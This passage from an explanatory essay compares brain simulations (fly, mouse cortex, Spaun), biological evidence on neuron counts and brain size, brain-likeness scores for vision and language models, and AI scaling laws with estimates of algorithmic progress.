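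The obvious check would be to replace the connectome with a random one and see whether the virtual fly still behaves well. Shiu and colleagues had run this kind of check on the brain model alone in 2024, which is a large part of why their results are convincing. Adding a body made the simulation look far more like an animal but provided little further evidence that the brain model was right.

### The mouse cortex and Spaun

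The most detailed large-scale simulation so far is of a mouse's cortex. Researchers in Japan and at the Allen Institute ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku and presented it in November 2025, according to the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (2025). The simulation has about 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. One second of activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*.

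Fugaku succeeded the K computer, which had simulated 1.73 billion point neurons in 2013. Fugaku is much faster, but the simulation on it has about 190 times fewer neurons because the researchers used the extra computing power to add detail. Judged by neuron count alone, this would be a large step backward.

The wiring is a weaker point. The researchers had to estimate nearly all of the connections because the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain contains just over 1% as many neurons as the simulation. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest, with activity flickering across its regions. Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute researcher who worked on the simulation, presented it as proof that such work is technically feasible. He told GEN that such simulations can run well "with enough computing power", but cautioned in GeekWire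 that this "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". He said that making it realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

Eliasmith's Spaun, from 2012, is a cruder copy of a brain than the Fugaku cortex, but it can see, remember and act. It has fewer than a third as many neurons, all of them point neurons. Its designers decided what each group of neurons should compute and then solved for the connection strengths that would produce that computation, rather than basing the wiring on a connectome or on statistics about real tissue.

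It is hard to say which of the fly, mouse cortex and Spaun simulations is the most advanced. The fly model has the fewest neurons but by far the most accurate wiring. The mouse cortex model has the most neurons and the most detailed ones, and Spaun can do the widest range of tasks. Fidelity is a better measure than size, but ranking the simulations by fidelity still doesn't rank them by ability.

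### The shortage of data

Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard that a model must meet before it counts as a brain emulation at all. In the web edition of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), an emulation has to

- include at least 95% of the neurons, across 95% of the brain's volume;
- follow an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses;
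- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use point neurons or something more detailed;
- run on the timescale of spikes.

Another edition sets the first threshold at 90% of neurons. Shiu's fly model has about 91% of the neurons in the published connectome, so it would meet only the lower threshold. It also treats all its neurons as identical apart from their connections, so it falls short on cell types. When Zanichelli and colleagues scored simulations of several species on ten features, none did well on all ten.

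*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short overview of the report's findings, names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Nobody has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the worm's neurons. Most such recordings measure calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. They sample it between 1 and 30 times a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes of a busy neuron. The recordings last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head fixed in place.

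The best methods can record about a million neurons in a mouse, or roughly 1% of its brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from ever recording the whole brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small animals, where researchers can record the activity and map the wiring of the same individual. If this work showed how to infer what a neuron does from its structure, modellers could use the same method on larger brains that they can map but not fully record.

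The overview also gives rough costs and dates.

| Brain | Neurons | Cost of an emulation project | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, larval zebrafish or similar | Under 1 million | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | Possibly within the decade |
| Mouse | 70 million | $1 billion or more | None given |
| Human | 86 billion | $10 billion or more | An international effort in about a decade or more |

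These estimates come from people who want the field to grow, in a document that encourages funders to enter it. One of them, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon Systems. The higher figures also depend on large reductions in the cost of mapping. Tracing and checking a neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. The overview's budgets of $1 billion for the mouse and $100 billion for the human would require costs of about $14 and a little over $1 per neuron.

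Better computing has contributed to the fall in cost. Researchers working by hand needed about 11 hours to reconstruct each neuron in an early image set of the fly brain. For FlyWire, AI software did most of the tracing, and people spent an average of 19 minutes per neuron correcting it. But the images and recordings that computers analyse still have to come from microscopes, surgery and months of work with animals.

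The hardware needed to simulate a mouse brain is already available. The web edition puts the requirement at 5 to 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which about 32 Nvidia A100 chips could supply at full speed. The other edition puts the processing at about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least 50 times less. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a well-funded laboratory could buy enough chips to meet either figure but would still lack a mouse connectome. Simulating a human brain would take about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, four to five times the speed of LineShine.

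According to the overview, the capacity to collect brain data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, while the computing used to train leading language models has recently grown that much every year. Progress in recording has sped up since 2008, but it still took 17 years to achieve about a hundredfold gain in the number of neurons and measurements per second combined. Someone who judged brain emulation by hardware growth would therefore expect it to advance far faster than it can, and would have expected a complete worm emulation decades ago.

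## Whether bigger or more brain-like systems are more able

The brain simulations built so far are too few, and can do too little, to show whether larger or more faithful ones are more able. Animals, people and artificial neural networks offer many more cases to compare. Biologists have counted neurons across species, and psychologists have compared people's brain volumes with their test scores. Researchers have also measured how closely activity in artificial networks matches activity recorded from brains.

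### Neuron counts across species

Species with larger brains handle complex information better on average, according to *Aging*, a review of research on elephants. But there are large exceptions, including the elephant. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) estimated that one adult male African elephant's brain held 257 billion neurons, three times the human average. If total neuron count determined ability, elephants would be far more capable than people.

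| | African elephant | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex | 10,752 | 80,064 |

An elephant has 97.5% of its neurons in its cerebellum. Its cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has about a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra cerebellar neurons may process signals from the trunk, or the very low sounds that elephants use to communicate. They conclude that people's greater cognitive ability is associated with the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain.

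That conclusion fits the data partly because the measure changed. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the best guide to a species' ability was the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that measure, elephants would rank above humans, with about three times as many neurons. There may be good reasons to leave out the cerebellum, but ranking humans first is weak evidence for a measure chosen after the neurons were counted.

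The human figure is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites three studies that found averages from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons in the cortex, and in each study some people had about twice as many as others. Still, the elephant's count is lower than that of every person in those studies.

Brain size relative to what is typical for an animal of that body size also has exceptions as a measure. It ranks humans first, but it ranks capuchin monkeys above great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly, and it gives the African elephant about the same score as a squirrel. Brain mass can mislead too, because neurons are packed unevenly. In hoofed mammals such as pigs and deer, the cortex makes up about 67% of the brain's mass but holds only 15% of its neurons, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*.

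Birds are an exception in the other direction. Ravens have much smaller brains than great apes but do about as well on tests of physical and social reasoning, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Neuron counts help explain this. *Bird brains* describes a study in which Olkowicz and colleagues found that songbirds (a group that includes crows and ravens) and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size.

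More of those neurons are also in the forebrain. For every neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, the bird equivalent of the cortex, and songbirds have 0.98, while mammals have only 0.26, according to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*. Among birds, species with more neurons in the pallium tend to invent more new behaviours, as *Recent developments in parrot cognition* notes.

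However, *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds might need more neurons than primates to do the same computation, because they lack pyramidal neurons, the cells that send long fibres between distant parts of a mammal's cortex. If so, neuron counts are only roughly comparable between birds and mammals, even when restricted to the relevant part of the brain.

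These findings make the neuron counts of large simulations harder to interpret. Most of the Digital Brain's neurons were in the cerebellum, and so were all the neurons in the later run on the K computer. Even if all of them were simulated accurately, the animal evidence suggests that they would add much less to general ability than the same number in the cortex.

### Brain volume and test scores among people

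Comparing people comes closer to isolating the effect of brain size than comparing species does, because people differ much less in their bodies, senses and ways of life. Most studies that compare people measure brain volume with MRI scans and give the same people intelligence tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports the main correlations between brain volume and test scores. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that brain volume accounts for.

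| Data | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies), over 8,000 people | 0.24 | 6% |
| Reanalysis, healthy adults only | 0.31 | 10% |
| Reanalysis, only studies with better intelligence tests | 0.39 | 15% |
| UK Biobank, one sample of 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 | 0.276 | 8% |

The higher figures come from smaller samples. There were only 1,758 healthy adults, according to *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) pooled 86 studies of more than 26,000 people in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*. They agree that the correlation is positive but say earlier meta-analyses differed too much to settle its size.

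The Biobank figure shows how little brain volume reveals about any one person. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score about 4 points above average. Knowing the volume of people's brains would narrow the spread of their likely scores only from 15 points to 14.4. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the chance that the larger-brained of two randomly chosen people has the higher score is

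$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.276)}{\pi} \approx 0.59$$

which is not much better than tossing a coin.

Men have substantially larger brains than women on average, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that differences in structure and connectivity probably compensate for the difference in size.

The correlation doesn't prove that extra volume causes higher scores, since good health or nutrition in childhood might improve both, but it does support the idea that size matters on average. Size should be about as informative as it can be among human brains, because they all follow nearly the same plan, yet it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores in the largest single sample. Brain simulations differ far more in their organisation, so their size should be an even poorer guide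 to ability.

### How researchers score likeness to a brain

Artificial networks make it possible to test likeness to a brain separately from size. The usual method asks whether a network's internal activity can predict what neurons do. Researchers show a set of pictures to a monkey and record from electrodes in its visual cortex. They then give the same pictures to a network and record the activity of the units in one of its layers. If X holds the network's activity for each picture and Y holds the neurons' responses, a computer looks for a table of weights W that makes

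$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The first term is the error in predicting the neurons as weighted sums of the units. The second penalises large weights, so that the fit doesn't depend on quirks of particular pictures.

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used recordings from 168 electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, taken while monkeys looked at 2,560 pictures. They fitted the weights on 90% of the pictures, used them to predict the responses to the other 10%, and repeated this ten times. The score is the correlation between predicted and real responses, divided by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings allows.

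A high score means that a simple calculation can recover much of the brain area's response from the network. A network can achieve this without spikes, realistic neurons or the brain's wiring, so it can still score very badly on the features that Zanichelli and colleagues use to grade brain simulations.

### Vision networks

Early results suggested that more able networks were also more brain-like. In work that began about a year after the 2012 network AlexNet, Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained only to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex better than one trained directly to predict those responses. A later comparison of many networks found a correlation of 0.92 between how well they classified pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and how well they predicted neurons' responses. Linsley, Rodriguez and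 colleagues (2023) point out in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the correlation was already weaker among the best networks of the time.

Linsley and colleagues tested 135 networks against new recordings from two monkeys and found that the more accurate networks had become worse at predicting neurons' responses. A network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet pictures predicted the responses as well as one with 84.9% accuracy. The new recordings covered only 95 neurons, in areas that respond strongly to faces, and 14 pictures per monkey. However, they saw the same decline in three larger sets of recordings from Brain-Score, a public benchmark.

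Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, put the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Of the hundreds of networks they compared with people, 111 classified pictures about as well as people did and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, the number of parameters was not significantly related to how well they predicted these responses.

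A likely reason is that the newer networks recognise objects in ways that people and monkeys don't, often relying on backgrounds or even watermarks rather than the parts of the object that people use. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people had marked as useful. These networks predicted the activity of neurons significantly better than the best ordinary ones, so high accuracy doesn't have to make a network less brain-like. But engineers who aim only at accuracy have no reason to add this training.

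Gokce and Schrimpf looked for the effect of scale under more controlled conditions. Instead of comparing networks that other people had built in different ways, they trained more than 600 from scratch, varying the design, the number of parameters and the amount of data. They scored each network's match to neurons in several visual areas. They also scored its match to behaviour, meaning whether it confused the same objects that primates confuse. Their results fit two curves:

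$$S_{\text{neurons}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16} \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

Here C is training compute in units of 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, and a perfect score is 1. The curves give these approximate values:

| Training compute, in FLOP | Match to neurons | Match to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.45 | 0.54 |

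The match to neurons can never pass 0.48, however much compute is used, but the match to behaviour keeps rising slowly, closely following the networks' accuracy. If the behaviour curve held indefinitely, a score of 0.9 would take roughly 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, about 200,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

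They also found that some kinds of network matched neurons fairly well before any training. Each unit in these networks takes input from a small patch of the picture, a design that already resembles the visual cortex. A network that cannot recognise anything can therefore get a moderate brain score, and among able networks the score stops rising while accuracy continues to improve.

It is unclear why the match levelled off in one set of studies and fell in the other. The networks that Linsley and colleagues compared differed in training data and methods as well as scale, which may account for the fall.

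*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) found that larger networks matched brain scans slightly better. The study trained networks of one design at several sizes and compared them with scans of eight people, each of whom saw 10,000 pictures. The average correlation with the scans rose from 0.096 for a network of 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one of 1.1 billion. The increase was consistent, and larger in brain areas far from the first stages of vision. But increasing the number of parameters about 50 times raised the correlation by only 11%, while training tripled the main model's correlation, from 0.03 to 0.09.

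The scores may also be getting worse at distinguishing between networks. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different vision models get similar scores on human brain scans. On the measure based on linear prediction, the best models predict a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brains do. The test has become too easy for the models, so it would not show further progress.

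### Language models

The first large studies of language models, by contrast, found that bigger models matched brain activity more closely. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used models of different sizes to predict the brain activity of three people who each listened to 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner. A model with 30 billion parameters did about 15% better than one with 125 million. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models with brain scans and found that similarity to the brain rose with model size and the amount of training data. This similarity was also highly correlated with the models' scores on widely used tests of ability.

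In the podcast study, the gains levelled off above 30 billion parameters. Antonello and colleagues suspected that their method caused this, because the largest models produced more numbers for each moment of the story than the 33,000 scans could support. The amount of brain data mattered far more than model size. Training on ten times as many stories improved predictions based on the smallest model by 122%.

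The gains from size may also come from the length of those lists of numbers. A bigger model represents each word with a longer list, which can improve the regression's fit even if the extra numbers mean nothing. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, corrected for this with untrained models of up to 66 billion parameters, whose lists are just as long but reflect no knowledge of language. After the correction, larger models predicted both brain scans and reading times less well than smaller ones.

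*The Platonic Brain* (2026) argues that larger models match brain scans better because of smoothness over time. The models' internal states and the scan signals both change gradually, and two such signals can appear to match without sharing any content.

Training makes a difference, whatever the effect of size. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that the successive layers of nine trained language models matched successive stages of the brain's response to speech. Untrained versions did not show this order and predicted brain activity very poorly.

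All these studies compare models that already differ in many ways. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead changed how brain-like a model was and tested how its ability changed. They trained each of three small language models to get worse at predicting brain scans of people reading stories while staying equally good at predicting words. For comparison, they trained other copies the same way but with the scans in shuffled order, which left those copies as brain-like as before.

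On more than 200 language tests, the less brain-like copies did worse overall. Copies trained to become more brain-like did better than the comparison copies in every setting. The results were weaker for GPT-2, one of the three models. The original models, which had none of this training, still beat the more brain-like copies in some settings.

This is the best evidence that likeness to a brain helps a model, because the experimenters controlled that likeness directly. But the scans recorded people's responses to the words of a story. Training a model to discard whatever predicts those responses may also make it discard some of what the words mean, which would make it worse at language whether or not it works like a brain. The experiment shows that brains and able language models share useful information about language, but not that a model has to process the information as a brain does,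 or that a more brain-like model would be better at mathematics or planning.

### Neuroscience methods applied to a video-game chip

Brain scores measure how closely a system's activity resembles a brain's, and several large brain simulations have been judged partly on whether their activity looks realistic. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much can be learned from activity in a system that engineers already understand completely. They used the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. Another team had photographed the chip, mapped how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator that tracks the voltage on every wire.

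Jonas and Kording had the simulator start up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They recorded every transistor, treated each switch from off to on as a spike, and then applied standard neuroscience methods.

| Method | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups with real roles, such as storing digital states | Suggested several types of transistor, though the chip has only one |
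| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 that all three games need, and 1,565 that none of them needs | Suggested that some transistors were specific to one game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | Those transistors don't directly control brightness |
| Averaging activity within regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
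| Testing whether one region's activity predicts another's | Some real influences between parts | Missed others that certainly exist |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | The chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip uses either one |

An engineering student would explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. None of the methods revealed this cycle, even with perfect data. Disabling transistors was especially misleading, since a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs is part of a general circuit, such as one for adding. Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone would not let neuroscientists understand the brain.

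A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain. Brains are analogue and far more parallel, a neuron has many more inputs than a transistor, and evolution doesn't work like a small team of designers. Methods developed for brains might therefore fail on a chip for reasons that don't apply to brains. Jonas and Kording raise this objection themselves and advise caution about generalising from processors, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is small, has one type of part and behaves the same way every time.

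Jonas and Kording's answer is strongest on size and noise but weaker on organisation. Relating a cell's activity to what an animal sees may work better if neighbouring neurons share a job, which they grant is arguably true of brains. They warn that this shared role may be an illusion, because neurons within one brain area often respond very differently. They also recorded the chip only while it was starting games, and they suggest that disabling transistors might have given more meaningful results if the chip had been repeating one operation, such as a single sum.

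Izhikevich's brain simulation produced brain-like rhythms. But if a chip running *Donkey Kong* has them too, they are weak evidence that a simulation computes what a brain computes.

The chip also offers some support for brain emulation. The simulator of the chip runs the original games correctly. Its makers built it from a wiring map and a description of how a transistor behaves, and they did not have to work out the chip's overall design from its activity. Researchers still lack an equally exact description of how neurons behave.

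## How closely AI performance has followed computing power

Developers can train two AI models with the same methods but different amounts of compute and see which does better. Nobody can test brain simulations this cleanly, which is a large part of why the case for hardware as a measure of progress is stronger. The case weakens when people compare models from different years, because methods improved along with the hardware, and researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

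### Experiments that vary compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives a probability of 10% to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. At 50%, the loss is about 0.7. Developers average the loss over many tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted a single formula to the final losses:

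$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having limited training data. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so training compute is about 6 × N × D.

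*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted constants as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. The table below applies them to Gopher, Chinchilla and a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data. It leaves out E, which is the same for all three.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute, in FLOP | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total above E |
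|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 |

The hypothetical model uses a hundred times as much compute as Chinchilla and has half as much avoidable loss. It would give the correct next token a probability about 13% higher, on geometric average, than Chinchilla does. The gain is modest for a hundredfold increase in compute, but developers can estimate it before training, which is valuable because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once.

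Gopher and Chinchilla used nearly the same amount of compute, yet Chinchilla did better. To match it, Gopher would have needed about 2.5 times as much data, and therefore 2.5 times as much compute. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. Developers at the time were following a 2020 study in which Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

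In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues had been rounded enough to bias predictions, and that the reported margins of error were implausibly narrow, since margins that tight would have required over 600,000 experiments. The new fit agreed with the other two methods Hoffmann and colleagues had used, so the practical advice still holds. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the formula's errors grow with the gap in compute between the models used to fit it and the model whose loss it predicts.

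Loss also differs from ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on whether the losses of small models predict how well larger ones do particular tasks. Performance followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Loss is a better guide when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. But we may not know in advance which abilities come with a given loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training, such as instruction tuning, can also change a model's scores substantially.

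### Chess, Go and weather forecasts

Records of older computer programs go back much further than those of language models. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected these records for five fields and compared the programs' performance with the computing power they used.

| Field | Average gain with ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained by computing power | Data points |
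|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Temperature forecasts, 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30 °F | 73% | 18 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Finding oil offshore (BP) | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

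In chess, tenfold computing power gave a large advantage of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players of games. A player with that advantage should score about 80% of the points available in games against the lower-rated opponent.

In every field, performance rose by roughly equal steps as computing power multiplied. In chess, this happens because each further move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must consider. If each side has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means considering a million. Weather models have a similar problem, since doubling their resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

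Between 1957 and 2019, the computing power used by chess programs grew about 38% a year. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase, that growth would account for about 34 of the 37.6 points that programs gained per year on average. However, programmers were also inventing better ways to search and judge positions, and a statistical comparison of this kind attributes the effect of any other improvement that happened at the same pace to computing power.

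Thompson and colleagues answer that their causal claim doesn't depend on the statistics, because people in these fields have tested the effect of computing power directly. The US weather agency, for example, can let a forecast that normally takes one hour run for two and check whether it becomes more accurate. Such tests establish that more computing helps, but not that it produced 94% of the improvement over several decades. Two of the other figures also rest on little data. Only 5 of about 200 papers on protein folding reported enough to estimate their computing power, and BP was the only one of four oil companies with usable records.

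Go is the clearest example of methods contributing a lot to performance. Computing power explains only about half of the variation in Go performance, and a new way of searching for moves, introduced in 2006, significantly improved play.

Tests of modern programs on old machines separate the contributions of hardware and software more directly. Thompson and colleagues cite one in which a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single 486 processor, a type found in personal computers in 1994. Deep Blue reached that level several years later, using a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions per second. The hardware of 1994 was therefore already sufficient for world-class chess, but nobody had written the program. Old chess programs also play much better on modern hardware, so either improvement alone would have raised the standard of play.

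Running today's program on an old machine can show how well it would have worked in 1994, but a commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* objects that it can't show whether anyone could have written it then. The commenter argues that programmers found the better methods by trial and error, which cheap computing made possible, and that they might never have run the experiments if each had cost twice as much.

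The large amount of compute needed for each improvement also affects how people should interpret news about computing. Growth in hardware is good news about progress only if one knows how much ability each increase adds. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI projects had been doubling roughly every three months, and many readers took this as a sign that very capable systems were closer than they had thought. Garfinkel (2019), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that it could equally mean such systems were further away. If developers had used more compute than people realised to achieve the known improvements in AI, then compute was less productive than people realised, and the growth was also harder to sustain.

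### Estimating the contribution of better methods

Researchers usually express improvements in methods as a fall in the compute needed for a fixed result. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today and methods improve threefold each year. After three years the same ability would take

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^3} = \frac{10^{25}}{27} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

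which is less than 4% of the original amount. Someone who judged models by training compute alone would rank the later model far below the earlier one, although the two were equally able.

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the losses of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the scaling law in which parameters and data become more productive every year:

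$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N q_N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D q_D)^{\beta}}$$

If q<sub>N</sub> is 2, a model performs as if it had twice its actual number of parameters, and q<sub>D</sub> is the equivalent multiplier for data. Assuming that both grow exponentially with time, the result was about 3× a year, or roughly 22,000× over the whole period. A later calculation with updated data gave a 95% range of 1.5× to 64×.

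Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured ability instead of loss. They used 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 tests. No single test covers the whole period, because old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard. Their method therefore gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty on one scale, and predicts a score from the difference between them. They then related a model's ability C to its training compute F:

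$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of a family share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual saving in compute was

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimated saving depends heavily on k. It was 4× a year using k from the Llama 2 family and 20× using k from Llama 3.1, with a full range of 1× to 50×. If compute appears to help less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. On the central estimate, better methods would have raised ability by about 0.3 points a year without any growth in training compute, which is more than half of the actual rise of 0.55.

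The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, reports much faster rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the post picks out the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them to show how fast the required compute fell. The median rate is 16× a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is 60×. Overall, the author expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

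These rates measure catch-up, or how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that already exists. Catching up is faster than achieving an ability first, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's review of the estimates gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually don't count the larger model's compute, so the saving looks bigger than it is.

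Trend lines drawn through only a few models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for the same performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, in a year.

The range of estimates matters because it compounds:

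| Annual improvement in methods | Source | Compute needed after three years for a result that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP today |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

After three years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 8,000, partly because researchers choose to measure different things. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved in less than one month. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that, among several well-known figures of around 3× or 4× a year, some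 concern the cost of training a model and another the cost of running one.

Developers' choices can also bias the estimates. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) criticises the 2024 study for assuming that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Suppose one company has much better methods than its rival and uses less data because it can still win. Its model will outperform the rival's despite the smaller dataset. A statistician who cannot see the difference in methods will conclude that data hardly matter, and will give too much credit to the passage of time.

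The bias can also go the other way, if the companies with the best methods use the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on which tendency was stronger. One piece of evidence suggests the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent for data, at about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. Taken at face value, this would mean the study overstated the growth rate ninefold, and threefold annual progress would shrink to about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two values could differ for many other reasons.

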